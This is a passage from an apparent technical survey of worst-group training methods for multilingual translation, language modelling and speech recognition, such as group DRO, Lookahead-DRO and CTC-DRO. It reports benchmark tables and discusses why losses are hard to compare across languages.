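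χ-IBR had the highest average and the highest score in Tamil, the worst-served language under every method. Compared with τ = 5, it gained between 0.69 and 0.80 points in German, French and Tamil and lost 0.56 in Turkish. The limit on the weights may explain the Turkish result. Zhou and colleagues set ρ to 0.3 here, which allows Turkish at most 19 percent of the training set, and only if no other language gets extra weight. At τ = 5 it gets 18 percent, and at τ = 100 nearly 25.

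The order was similar for translation into English:

| Method | German | French | Tamil | Turkish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampling | 29.98 | 30.32 | 15.81 | 19.85 | 23.99 |
| Temperature sampling, τ = 5 | 29.25 | 31.60 | 16.31 | 21.89 | 24.76 |
| Temperature sampling, τ = 100 | 28.75 | 30.71 | 15.80 | 22.44 | 24.43 |
| Group DRO | 26.72 | 29.13 | 15.78 | 21.89 | 23.38 |
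| χ-IBR | 29.67 | 31.75 | 16.48 | 22.33 | 25.06 |

Again, group DRO was worse than τ = 100 in every language, and χ-IBR had the best Tamil score, though only by 0.17 points.

Both parts of χ-IBR seem to matter. In translation out of English, replacing group DRO's objective with the χ² ball raised the average by 0.98 points, and switching to iterated best response added another 0.73. Resampling was less reliable with the worst-fraction rule, raising the average from 23.97 to 24.52 into English but leaving it at 19.82 out of English.

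The size of χ-IBR's lead is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues kept its learning rate higher for longer than they did for the fixed sampling methods, which may explain part of the gain. They tried only three values of τ and report one score for each setting, with no measure of variation between random seeds. They describe the extra computation as negligible, but they don't count the ordinary model they first have to train to get the baseline losses. A developer could use that computing time to try another value of τ.

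### MultiDDS after longer training

Zhou and colleagues also reran MultiDDS on Wang and colleagues' TED talks, with more training steps and larger batches. These are the average scores before and after the change:

| Average BLEU | Proportional, original | MultiDDS, original | Proportional, rerun | MultiDDS, rerun | χ-IBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, Related | 24.88 | 25.26 | 28.38 | 28.28 | 28.71 |
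| Into English, Diverse | 26.68 | 26.65 | 29.45 | 29.56 | 29.74 |
| Out of English, Related | 15.49 | 17.17 | 21.46 | 21.88 | 22.21 |

Scores rose by about 3 to 6 points, far more than the difference between any two sampling methods in the same set-up. MultiDDS then scored about the same as proportional sampling on translation into English, but still led by 0.42 points on translation out of English.

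The best fixed rule also changed. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, τ = 5 beat proportional sampling by more than a point when translating from English into the Related set, but in the rerun, proportional sampling was the best of the three fixed rules. Zhou and colleagues say that τ = 100 oversamples the smallest corpora, which have only a few thousand sentences each, so heavily that the model fits them perfectly. Longer training would make this worse. A comparison between a worst-group method and temperature sampling therefore means little unless the developer has tuned τ for that length of training.

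χ-IBR's lead over MultiDDS was 0.18 points on the Diverse set, which is small enough to be chance if scores vary between seeds as much as they did for Wang and colleagues. Nor did χ-IBR always do best for the languages with the least data. Into English, Azerbaijani had the lowest score in the Related set and reached 14.68 with χ-IBR and 14.97 with MultiDDS. Out of English, Azerbaijani was better with χ-IBR, at 8.49 against 8.04, but Belarusian was better with MultiDDS, at 15.04 against 13.84.

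The language weights show one clear advantage of setting them by loss. χ-IBR gave Korean extra weight throughout training, whereas MultiDDS and temperature sampling both reduced its share. χ-IBR gave Hindi, a low-resource language here, extra weight only at the beginning, until the model had learned it fairly well.

### Preparing for languages outside the training set

Group DRO protects the languages in its training data, but many languages have few or no labelled examples, and a model has to adapt to them later. Ponti, Aralikatte and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax and Neyman-Pearson Meta-Learning for Outlier Languages*, studied this case with model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting parameters from which a model can learn a new language quickly. For each training language, MAML makes a trial update on a few examples, then measures the loss Lᵢ on other examples. It adjusts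 the starting parameters to lower the mean of these losses.

The mean loss across the training languages is a poor guide if those languages are unrepresentative. Ponti and colleagues point out that Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically labelled text, covered only 18 of the world's 245 language families. They tried two alternatives to minimizing the mean loss.

Minimax MAML minimises the highest Lᵢ. As in group DRO, an adversary learns weights that favour the languages with the highest losses. Neyman–Pearson MAML, named after a criterion in statistics, minimises the mean on the condition that no Lᵢ exceeds a threshold r, which the researchers set at 0.1. Each language gets a penalty weight λᵢ, which is never negative, and the model minimises

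(1/n + λ₁)L₁ + … + (1/n + λₙ)Lₙ − r(λ₁ + … + λₙ)

while the adversary adjusts the penalty weights to maximise it. λᵢ rises while the language's loss is above r and shrinks towards zero when it is below. This resembles the minimum standard that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose, because a language that meets the threshold loses its priority, and several languages can have priority at once.

The researchers trained each version separately with two optimisers. The standard optimiser updates each player as if the other will stay fixed. The second, labelled "anticipating" in the tables, updates each player while accounting for the other's next update.

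The first experiment tested part-of-speech tagging. The model learned from 99 collections of labelled text and was tested in 14 languages that belong to small families or have no known relatives. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds.

| Tagging, F1 | Average, no examples | Average, 20 examples | Minimum, no examples | Minimum, 20 examples |
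|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on all languages | 51.01 | 68.66 | 14.34 | 40.83 |
| MAML | 51.50 | 69.46 | 24.11 | 44.92 |
| Minimax | 51.82 | 69.55 | 20.41 | 45.83 |
| Minimax, anticipating | 52.46 | 70.25 | 16.42 | 45.21 |
| Neyman–Pearson | 51.68 | 69.65 | 26.81 | 45.25 |
| Neyman–Pearson, anticipating | 53.05 | 69.98 | 22.55 | 48.12 |

All four new versions had slightly higher averages than MAML. With 20 examples of the new language, they also had higher minimums. Without any examples, however, three of the four, including both minimax versions, had a lower minimum than MAML. This may be because MAML and its variants prepare a model to learn from examples, so their objectives do not directly reward good performance without examples. The worst training language may also have little in common with the worst test language. The adversary favoured training languages such as Coptic,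 which has a rare script, and Vietnamese, which had no relatives in the training data.

The second test was question answering in eight languages, scored by the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly:

| Question answering, exact match | Average, no examples | Average, 20 examples | Minimum, no examples | Minimum, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on all languages | 46.76 | 53.51 | 42.33 | 49.47 |
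| MAML | 46.60 | 52.02 | 42.75 | 48.24 |
| Minimax | 48.33 | 53.49 | 41.01 | 49.21 |
| Minimax, anticipating | 46.87 | 51.40 | 41.01 | 47.11 |
| Neyman–Pearson | 46.71 | 52.76 | 40.39 | 48.80 |
| Neyman–Pearson, anticipating | 48.02 | 52.66 | 37.44 | 48.88 |

Here all four new versions lowered the minimum when the model had no examples, and joint training had the highest minimum when it had 20. The ranking also depends heavily on the measure. Without examples, the anticipating Neyman–Pearson version had the lowest minimum of the six methods by exact match but the highest by F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers. Its minimum F1 was 53.96, against 51.10 for MAML.

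Ponti and colleagues report gains in both average and minimum performance in their abstract, but in their introduction they more accurately call the results for the minimum "mixed". They suggest that question answering did worse because its dataset has far fewer training languages.

### Average gains without a higher minimum

Another test on unseen languages comes from de Lhoneux and colleagues' work on parsing. Their method trains on the language with the highest recent loss with probability φ. An additional component learns which languages to propose. It gets a reward when the training program selects a batch in the language it proposed and a penalty when the program skips that batch.

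The new method raised the average score over 30 unseen languages, but not the lowest score. With mBERT, Akkadian scored between 1.9 and 3.0 under the three fixed sampling methods and between 1.4 and 1.6 under the new one. Assyrian's best score rose from 6.4 to 11.3, but a parser that gets 11 percent of words right is still of little use. Neither language was in mBERT's original training data, so new text would probably help them more than any choice of objective.

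Giving the worst language absolute priority also lowered the scores of some others. Tagalog scored 65.4 with both uniform sampling and φ = 0, but 56.5 with φ = 1. The average fell by only 0.3 points, so this loss is hard to see in it.

### Languages as groups in Swiss court decisions

With languages as groups, plain group DRO did better on legal text than in translation, though methods for reducing gaps between groups otherwise had disappointing results in the legal study. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) tested group DRO and three other such methods on legal documents from four jurisdictions. For the Swiss data, a model reads the facts of a case and predicts whether the Federal Supreme Court approved or dismissed the request. About 50,000 of the 85,000 decisions are in German, 31,000 in French and 4,000 in Italian.

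The scores are macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the possible outcomes. The researchers trained separate models with the same Swiss cases grouped by language, area of law and region:

| Grouping | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 67.8 | 70.5 | 65.0 | 69.9 |
| Area of law | 69.4 | 57.5 | 56.9 | 52.6 |
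| Region | 69.7 | 67.7 | 63.9 | 60.2 |

Group DRO with languages as groups improved the average score and raised the lowest score by 4.9 points. The standard deviation between languages fell from 2.1 to 0.6. Equal sampling alone lowered the lowest score to 61.7, so the gain did not come from showing the model more Italian.

With the other two groupings, group DRO lowered both the average score and the worst group's score. Chalkidis and colleagues tested ten groupings across the four datasets, and group DRO raised the lowest score in four and lowered it in six. They conclude that none of the methods consistently reduces the gaps, and suggest that such methods do better in controlled experiments than on real data, where the mix of groups and outcomes changes over time. A single success among ten groupings could be partly luck, especially as the test has few Italian cases.

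The Swiss task may still suit group DRO better than translation does. The model chooses between the same two outcomes in every language, so losses are roughly comparable across languages. Training also starts from a pretrained multilingual model, and three languages are less likely to exhaust its capacity. Chalkidis and colleagues did not test these explanations.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work that treats languages as groups has mostly used variants of group DRO or related methods, such as Fan and colleagues' GRAPE. In speech recognition, Bartelds and colleagues used a modified form of group DRO to cut the worst language's character error rate by about 9 percent in a test with balanced data in 18 languages.

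*Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) fine-tunes language models with multitask optimisers such as MGDA. Across four models and three methods, average scores in the training languages were 1.6 to 2.9 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Part of this gain came from balancing the data. Qwen3-8B averaged 67.6 with ordinary fine-tuning, 68.1 with balanced batches and 69.5 with CAGrad, another method for resolving conflicts between gradients. MGDA and CAGrad do not simply minimise the highest loss. The average can also rise while a badly served language's score falls, as happened with Akkadian in parsing.

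## Whether losses can be compared across languages

Group DRO gives the most weight to the language with the highest training loss. This helps only if a high loss means that the model performs poorly on that language and could improve. But a loss can also be high for reasons that extra training does not change, such as a language that is hard to predict, a tokenizer that splits its text into few tokens, or long recordings.

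### Entropy and shortfall

Michel and colleagues split a language model's expected loss on language i into two parts:

loss on language i = H(pᵢ) + KL(pᵢ ‖ p_θ)

H(pᵢ) is the entropy of the language's text, which is the loss of a perfect model that assigns every possible next token its true probability. Even that model cannot predict a writer's next word with certainty. Training can reduce only the second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and measures how much the model's loss exceeds the perfect model's.

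Suppose a model has a loss of 3.1 on language A, whose entropy is 3.0, and a loss of 2.3 on language B, whose entropy is 1.5. A worst-group objective prioritizes A because its loss is higher, although training can reduce that loss by at most 0.1 and could reduce B's by up to 0.8. It would still prioritize A if B's loss rose to 3.0.

Oren and colleagues saw this happen with topics in English text. When they used raw losses, their worst-fraction rule made the model focus almost entirely on difficult topics, such as long news stories.

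### How tokenization changes the loss

Language models usually average the loss over tokens, so the result depends on how many tokens the tokenizer splits the text into. If a sentence has a total loss of 60 and is split into 20 tokens, the loss per token is 3.0 and the perplexity is about 20. If the same sentence is split into 40 tokens and the total loss is unchanged, the loss per token is 1.5 and the perplexity is about 4.5, even though the model predicts the sentence no better.

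*Apples to Apples?* (2026) measured this effect with 50 small monolingual models, covering ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. The models were trained on parallel data, which has the same content in every language. Loss per token correlated strongly with the number of tokens in the test text (−0.93), so a language whose text took more tokens seemed easier. Dividing the total loss by bytes or characters instead did not solve the problem. Loss per byte correlated with the number of bytes at −0.94, and loss per character with the number of characters at −0.81.

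The total loss on parallel sentences did not correlate significantly with any of the three lengths. With only ten languages, the test could have missed a moderate correlation, and the correlation with length in characters was −0.38.

The same paper tested BLOOM in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. BLOOM had seen little Russian, but Russian ranked best by perplexity because the tokenizer breaks unfamiliar text into many small pieces. A worst-group rule that used loss per token would give Russian no priority in such a model. Chinese ranked worst by loss per byte and per character, although it had the second-largest share of the training data. Only total loss ranked the four languages in order of how much training data they had.

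Even a total loss depends on how the translator words the text. *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2026) compared English sentences with four German versions of each, two translations and two heavy paraphrases. For 47 percent of the sentences, some German versions had a higher loss than the English and others had a lower one. In all four original sets, German had a lower average loss than English, at 6.43 to 6.64 against 6.91. But when the researchers sorted the versions of each sentence by loss and built new sets from them, the German average ranged from 5.89 to 7.23.

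This is a weaker objection to total loss than it seems. Poelman and de Lhoneux averaged loss over tokens, and an ordinary test set would not contain only the easiest or hardest wording of every sentence. *Apples to Apples?* repeated the test using total loss and only the two translations. English had the lower loss with either translation, and the ranking stabilized at about 500 sentences.

A developer could use a parallel dev set to decide which language to prioritize, even if the training data is not parallel. But total loss still includes each language's own entropy, and many languages have no reliable parallel text.

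### Subtracting a baseline loss

Oren and colleagues correct for differences in entropy by subtracting an estimate of each group's entropy from its loss. They call the result a baselined loss. If the estimates are accurate, the baselined losses in the earlier example are 0.1 for A and 0.8 for B, so the rule selects B.

They estimated the entropy of each topic with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one alone. The estimates are far from perfect, but they only need to be off by the same amount for every group. For example, adding 2 to every baseline lowers all the baselined losses by 2 and leaves their order unchanged.

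The error is unlikely to be so even across languages. A monolingual model trained on a small corpus has a loss well above the language's entropy. Suppose the entropy is 2.0, the monolingual model's loss is 3.5 and the multilingual model's is 3.4. The baselined loss is then −0.1, which makes the language seem well served even though the multilingual model's loss is 1.4 above the entropy. Subtracting a baseline can therefore hide the disadvantage of having little data. Zhou and colleagues took their baselines from an ordinary multilingual model, which carries a similar risk because a language that the ordinary model performs poorly on gets a high baseline.

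The baseline model also needs the same tokenizer as the model being trained. *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (2026) compares a multilingual model with monolingual ones that have their own tokenizers. In Telugu, the multilingual model has lower perplexity than the monolingual one (39.70 against 42.34) but uses more bits per byte (0.409 against 0.373). Bits per byte is a fair measure here because both models predict the same text, and it shows a shortfall that perplexity does not. The figures imply that a token covers about 13 bytes of Telugu in the multilingual model and 14.5 in the monolingual one, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

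### Lookahead-DRO

Michel and colleagues tried to avoid baselines with Lookahead-DRO. Group DRO chooses weights by the current losses, whereas Lookahead-DRO chooses them by what the losses would be after the next training step. It uses the approximation that explains transfer and interference, in which a step of size λ on language j changes the loss on language i to about

Lᵢⱼ = ℓᵢ − λ gᵢ·gⱼ

where ℓᵢ is the current loss on language i and gᵢ is its gradient. These values form a matrix with a row for each language's loss and a column for each language the model could train on.

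Suppose language A has a loss of 3.00 and language B a loss of 2.95. Both gradients have length 1, their dot product is −0.5 because the languages interfere, and λ is 0.1.

| | After a step on A | After a step on B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on A | 2.90 | 3.05 |
| Loss on B | 3.00 | 2.85 |

Training only on A, the current worst language, lowers its loss to 2.90 but raises B's to 3.00, so the highest loss does not fall. If two-thirds of the step goes to A and one-third to B, both losses become 2.95.

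The algorithm finds such weights by solving a game. One player chooses training weights w for the columns, the other chooses weights v for the rows, and the result is

min over w, max over v, of vᵀLw

The row player puts all its weight on whichever language would have the highest loss after the step. The column player therefore picks the training mixture that minimizes this highest loss. If several mixtures are equally good, the algorithm uses the most even one.

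This tie-break matters when the worst language can no longer improve. Its gradient is then zero, so no training mixture changes its loss, and all mixtures are equally good as long as that loss remains the highest. In this case, Lookahead-DRO trains on all languages equally, whereas group DRO would keep adding weight to the one that cannot improve. If the languages do not affect one another and λ is small, Lookahead-DRO trains only on the worst one, as the plain maximum would. If all gradients are identical, it again weights the languages equally.

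Gradients measured on small batches are noisy, and small errors in the matrix can change the solution completely. Michel and colleagues therefore change the weights gradually, as in group DRO. They recompute the gradient products only every 100 or 1,000 steps, because each recomputation requires a separate gradient for each language.

They first tested Lookahead-DRO on the toy problem with a cluster of similar languages and one outlier. They modified the problem so that the model could not come within a distance of 1.25 of the outlier. Group DRO moved the model to the edge of this forbidden region, where it got stuck. Lookahead-DRO also moved the model to the edge, but then along it towards the cluster, which lowered the other languages' losses without raising the outlier's.

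Lookahead-DRO still compares raw losses. It stops favouring a high-entropy language once that language stops improving, but a language that is improving slowly can keep priority over one with a larger shortfall.

### Two measures and two winners in 39 languages

Michel and colleagues then trained language models on 39 languages from mC4. The languages belong to 12 families and use 12 scripts, and English had 55 times as much data as Yoruba. Each model trained for 300,000 steps, or about 39 billion tokens. The researchers also trained a monolingual model for each language, both to supply baselines and to score the multilingual models by relative perplexity:

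relative perplexity = (multilingual perplexity − monolingual perplexity) / monolingual perplexity

A multilingual perplexity of 30 against a monolingual one of 10 gives a relative perplexity of 200 percent. Lower is better on both measures.

| Method | Average perplexity | Worst perplexity | Average relative perplexity, % | Worst relative perplexity, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampling | 48.7 | 135.5 | 358.3 | 1170.7 |
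| Temperature sampling, τ = 3.33 | 24.0 | 41.2 | 130.6 | 213.7 |
| Uniform sampling | 23.9 | 48.7 | 128.2 | 198.1 |
| Group DRO | 24.5 | 35.1 | 142.7 | 286.7 |
| Group DRO with baselines | 23.9 | 50.7 | 127.3 | 168.5 |
| Lookahead-DRO | 23.6 | 55.5 | 126.0 | 191.7 |
| Monolingual models | 10.6 | 25.3 | 0 | 0 |

Without baselines, group DRO had the lowest perplexity on its worst language of the multilingual models, but its worst relative perplexity was the second highest, after proportional sampling. With baselines, group DRO had the lowest worst relative perplexity, but its worst absolute perplexity was higher than under uniform sampling.

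Each version did best on the measure it was trained to minimise. Minimising the highest baselined loss also minimises the highest relative perplexity, because the logarithm of one plus the relative perplexity is the model's loss minus the monolingual model's loss. The experiment therefore shows that worst-group training can lower a chosen maximum, but it does not settle which maximum to choose.

Lookahead-DRO had the best averages, but its perplexity on its worst language was higher than that of every other method except proportional sampling. Its worst relative perplexity was 2.92 times the monolingual model's perplexity, compared with 2.98 times for uniform sampling. This 2 percent difference could easily be noise, and Michel and colleagues do not report how much these results vary between runs. They prefer Lookahead-DRO to group DRO with baselines because its relative perplexity is nearly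 as good and it does not require 39 extra models.

Relative perplexity is the better guide to how much a language could still gain, because absolute perplexity includes the language's entropy. But relative perplexity is measured against a monolingual baseline, and a monolingual Yoruba model has so little data to learn from that matching it is a low standard. The shortfall from the baseline is also measured per token, so if two languages have the same total shortfall per sentence and one takes twice as many tokens, its shortfall per token is half as large.

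### Why speech losses grow with length

Losses in speech recognition have a further problem. Many systems use connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The model divides a recording into short frames and, for each frame, assigns a probability to every character and to a blank symbol. An alignment picks one symbol per frame. Merging adjacent repeats and then deleting blanks turns an alignment into a transcript, so "c, c, blank, a, t" becomes "cat". The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all alignments that give the correct transcript.

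Suppose an untrained model gives each of ten symbols a probability of 0.1 in every frame, and the correct transcript is "ab". A recording of 10 frames has 495 correct alignments, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, so the loss is 16.8. A recording of 20 frames has 7,315 correct alignments, each with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the loss is 37.2. The longer recording has a higher loss because the number of alignments grows much more slowly than the probability of each one shrinks. Training lowers both losses, but longer recordings still tend to have higher ones.

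Bartelds and colleagues found that group DRO gave extra weight to Spanish, which had many long recordings, even though Spanish had one of the lowest error rates. In one of their six-language sets, recordings average 11.1 seconds in Spanish and 4.8 in German. With group DRO, the character error rate (CER) of MMS, Meta's speech model, rose from 7.2 to 8.4 percent in Spanish but from 5.4 to 27.6 percent in German. In English, where recordings average 5.0 seconds, it rose from 11.1 to 27.0 percent.

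Dividing each recording's loss by its length did not help. In another set, the worst language's CER was 60.8 percent with ordinary training and 86.6 percent with group DRO. Dividing the loss by the number of frames raised the group DRO figure to 91.5 percent, and dividing it by the number of characters in the transcript raised it to 170.7 percent. The researchers explain that the division also shrinks the gradients of long recordings, from which the model has the most to learn. They did not test dividing only the losses that set the language weights, which would have avoided this effect.

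Subtracting a baseline is also difficult for speech. A bigram model can estimate how hard each language's text is, but Bartelds and colleagues know of no simple model that does this reliably for speech, and training a full model for each language would take a lot of computation.

### CTC-DRO

Their alternative, CTC-DRO, changes group DRO in two ways. First, it matches batches by length. Each batch contains a fixed total of about 50 seconds of recordings in one language, which is roughly ten German recordings or four Spanish ones in the set above. It adds up the losses in the batch instead of averaging them, so a language no longer gets a higher loss just because its recordings are longer. It updates the weights once every language has had at least one batch.

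This matches the amount of audio but not of text. In the same set, a batch contains about 600 characters of Spanish but only 200 of Japanese.

The second change limits how much weight a language with a persistently high loss can collect. For language i with loss Lᵢ and weight qᵢ, the update is

qᵢ ← qᵢ e^(ηLᵢ/(qᵢ + α)), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

Group DRO has only ηLᵢ in the exponent. Dividing by qᵢ + α makes the weight grow more slowly as it gets larger. If the losses stayed constant, the weights of n languages would settle at

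qᵢ = Lᵢ(1 + nα) / (L₁ + … + Lₙ) − α

as long as none of these values is negative. Take the three languages with constant losses of 2, 2 and 3, for which group DRO eventually puts almost all the weight on the third:

| α | Weight of each language with loss 2 | Weight of the language with loss 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

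At α = 0, the weights are proportional to the losses. Training with these weights moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the sum of the squared losses, an objective between the mean and the maximum. As α becomes very large, qᵢ hardly affects the exponent, and the update takes the same form as in group DRO, with a step size of η/α.

CTC-DRO does not identify which part of a loss is irreducible. A language with a high irreducible loss still gets more weight than it should, but when α is small, it can no longer take nearly all the weight from the others. The researchers tried α values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

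### Results in 14 settings

Bartelds and colleagues presented the final results at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They fine-tuned MMS and XLS-R, two speech models pretrained on more than 400,000 hours of audio each, on five sets of six languages. For two of the sets they also ran a version with more data, which was uneven across languages. The ordinary models used length-matched batches too. The table gives the CER of the worst-served language in percent:

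| Language set | MMS, ordinary | MMS, group DRO | MMS, CTC-DRO | XLS-R, ordinary | XLS-R, group DRO | XLS-R, CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8 | 86.6 | 56.8 | 64.9 | 78.4 | 57.6 |
| 2 | 49.4 | 55.5 | 44.4 | 68.8 | 58.8 | 45.0 |
| 3 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 31.3 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 32.2 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 21.8 | 18.4 | 29.7 | 25.6 | 24.2 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 114.8 | 92.9 | 71.5 |
| 1, more data | 67.5 | 96.3 | 62.8 | 92.1 | 90.8 | 67.5 |
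| 2, more data | 66.9 | 105.4 | 48.1 | 97.2 | 102.9 | 51.4 |

Plain group DRO raised the worst error rate in seven of the 14 settings and the average in all 14. CTC-DRO lowered the worst error rate in all 14 and the average in 13. The largest relative reduction in the worst rate was 47.1 percent, for Cantonese in the bottom row.

Even after these reductions, many of the models were barely usable. In 10 of the 14 settings, the worst error rate remained above 44 percent. The largest improvements came where ordinary training had almost completely failed, with error rates near or above 100 percent.

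The worst-performing language can depend on the measure here too. With MMS and CTC-DRO on set 4, Urdu has the highest character error rate, but Western Mari, a language spoken in Russia, has the highest word error rate.

Group DRO is less erratic when the groups share a language, which makes their losses easier to compare. Swain, van Zee and Søgaard (2024), in *On Mitigating Performance Disparities in Multilingual Speech Recognition*, fine-tuned OpenAI's Whisper separately in 16 languages, with men and women as the groups. Group DRO cut the average gap in word error rate from 0.6 to 0.2 percentage points and barely changed the overall rate. But the gap narrowed because the rate for women, the better-served group, rose from 9.9 to 10.3 percent, while the rate for men stayed at 10.5 percent.

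### Which part of CTC-DRO matters

Bartelds and colleagues removed each change in turn on set 5:

| CER on set 5, % | MMS, worst | MMS, average | XLS-R, worst | XLS-R, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.0 | 26.0 | 114.8 | 29.9 |
| Group DRO | 62.2 | 29.2 | 92.9 | 36.8 |
| CTC-DRO | 57.5 | 24.3 | 71.5 | 23.8 |
| Without length-matched losses | 84.6 | 29.5 | 115.2 | 50.6 |
| Without smoothing | 102.1 | 97.9 | 194.2 | 61.4 |

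With length-matched losses but no smoothing, MMS failed in every language. Plain group DRO, which has neither change, did far better, so adding length-matched losses alone made group DRO much worse. A likely reason is that the sum of a batch's losses is several times larger than their mean, so the weights move much faster at the same step size. The experiment therefore shows that the two changes work well together, but it probably exaggerates how much smoothing would improve a well-tuned group DRO.

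The weights fit this account of why smoothing helps. With group DRO and XLS-R, nearly all the weight stayed on a single language for long periods. With CTC-DRO, Japanese, the worst-performing language, always had one of the two highest weights, and only the weights for German and English ever fell below 0.1.

Halving the length of the batches also lowered the worst CER of the MMS model from 90.0 to 79.5 percent without any worst-group method. CTC-DRO reduced it further, to 52.3 percent. With XLS-R and the shorter batches, CTC-DRO lowered the worst CER from 101.9 to 85.8 percent, but the average rose from 29.0 to 30.3 percent.

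### Checkpoints and random seeds

Bartelds and colleagues chose checkpoints in a way that favours CTC-DRO over ordinary training. For the ordinary model, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest dev loss, but for the two DRO methods they reported the one with the lowest worst-language CER on the dev set. They also tried six combinations of η and α for CTC-DRO. Part of its advantage may therefore come from choosing a checkpoint by the measure reported in the table. This cannot explain all of it, because they chose the group DRO checkpoints in the same way and half of those still did worse than ordinary training. Choosing the ordinary model's checkpoint by worst-language CER as well would show how much the selection contributed.

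The results in the main table come from one run each. The researchers repeated sets 1 and 3, where the improvements were smallest, with four random seeds:

| Worst CER, mean ± standard deviation, % | Ordinary | CTC-DRO | Runs in which CTC-DRO was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, MMS | 58.7 ± 2.1 | 56.6 ± 1.1 | 3 of 4 |
| Set 1, XLS-R | 76.4 ± 15.0 | 58.6 ± 2.5 | 4 of 4 |
| Set 3, MMS | 32.0 ± 1.6 | 31.3 ± 0.7 | 2 of 4 |
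| Set 3, XLS-R | 33.2 ± 1.0 | 34.7 ± 2.2 | 2 of 4 |

The improvement disappears on set 3. The fall from 34.2 to 31.3 percent with MMS in the main table is due in large part to an ordinary run that was worse than usual. Bartelds and colleagues expect the larger improvements on the other sets to hold up, which is plausible. But ordinary XLS-R training varied by 15 points on set 1, so a single run doesn't reliably show how large an improvement is.

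### Other languages' losses

Training with CTC-DRO takes about 1 percent longer than ordinary training, not counting the search for η and α. To check whether CTC-DRO harms the best-served languages, Bartelds and colleagues averaged the lowest CER from each setting. With one hour of data per language, the average was 3.0 percent for ordinary training, 3.7 for CTC-DRO and 6.6 for group DRO. The difference from ordinary training was statistically significant for group DRO (p = 0.0068) but not for CTC-DRO (p = 0.19). With more data, the averages were 7.1, 7.0 and 6.4 percent, in the same order, with no significant differences.

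Looking only at the best language in each setting misses increases in error rate in other well-served languages. On set 5, CTC-DRO doubled MMS's error rate in German, from 5.4 to 10.9 percent, and raised it in Hebrew from 30.2 to 39.2 percent.

The increases in error are easier to see in the test with 18 languages. With balanced data, CTC-DRO lowered the worst character error rate (CER) from 66.1 to 60.2 percent with MMS and from 94.9 to 86.2 percent with XLS-R, a relative reduction of about 9 percent in both cases. With MMS, however, CER rose for 12 of the 18 languages, and the average rose from 19.9 to 20.5 percent. With XLS-R, the average fell from 40.1 to 33.2 percent, but Khmer's CER rose from 67.7 to 86.2 percent, the highest of any language.

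Some of the largest increases in error were in low-resource languages that had low error rates with the ordinary models. With the larger, uneven dataset, CTC-DRO raised MMS's error rate from 5.5 to 16.6 percent in Swati, a language of southern Africa, and from 6.7 to 12.8 percent in Guarani, a language of South America. The error rate in the worst language, Min Nan Chinese, fell only from 70.6 to 70.0 percent.

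## What the best-served languages lose, and how model size matters

With CTC-DRO and the larger dataset, the error rate in Swati tripled, while the rate in Min Nan Chinese, the worst-served language, hardly changed. The model may have had little left to learn about Min Nan Chinese, or another way of training might have served both languages better. The answer depends on whether the model is on the Pareto front, where no language can improve unless another gets worse.

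### A front in numbers

Suppose a developer can train five models for two languages, one with 90 percent of the data and one with 10 percent.

| Model | Loss, high-resource | Loss, low-resource | Mean weighted by data | Equal mean | Maximum | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 3.0 | Mean weighted by data |
| Q | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.32 | 1.80 | 2.4 | Equal mean |
| R | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.65 | 1.85 | 2.1 | None of the three |
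| S | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.0 | Maximum |
| T | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.79 | 2.15 | 2.6 | None of the three |

The points P, Q, R and S form the Pareto front. From P to Q, the high-resource language gets worse by 0.2 and the low-resource language improves by 0.6. From Q to R, the high-resource language gets worse by 0.4 and the low-resource language improves by 0.3. From R to S, the high-resource language gets worse by another 0.4, but the low-resource language improves by only 0.1. Minimizing the maximum loss across languages still means choosing S over R.

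Model T lies inside the front because Q and R are both better in both languages. Moving from T to R would improve the low-resource language nearly as much as moving to S, and would improve the high-resource language too, which loses 0.3 under S. A developer who compared only T and S might conclude that fairness requires this loss.

### How sampling weights divide a model's capacity

In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) measured the front for languages with almost unlimited data. They trained over 200 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. Most models learned two language pairs, such as English into German and into Chinese, with at least 600 million sentences per pair. The weight p on the first pair ranged from 0 to 1.

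For each pair, the test loss of a model with N parameters followed

L = β N^(−α) + E

where E is the loss that would remain at any size. Changing the weights changed β but left α and E about the same. Doubling the model's size therefore divides the reducible part of the loss by 2^α, whatever the mixture.

The researchers used this law to calculate how much of the model each pair gets. They define a pair's effective number of parameters as the size at which a model trained on that pair alone would reach the same loss. Setting β_p N^(−α) equal to β₁ N_eff^(−α), where β₁ belongs to the single-pair model, gives

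N_eff / N = (β₁ / β_p)^(1/α)

The right-hand side does not contain N, so a pair's share of the parameters is the same in small and large models. In translation out of English, this share was usually close to p.

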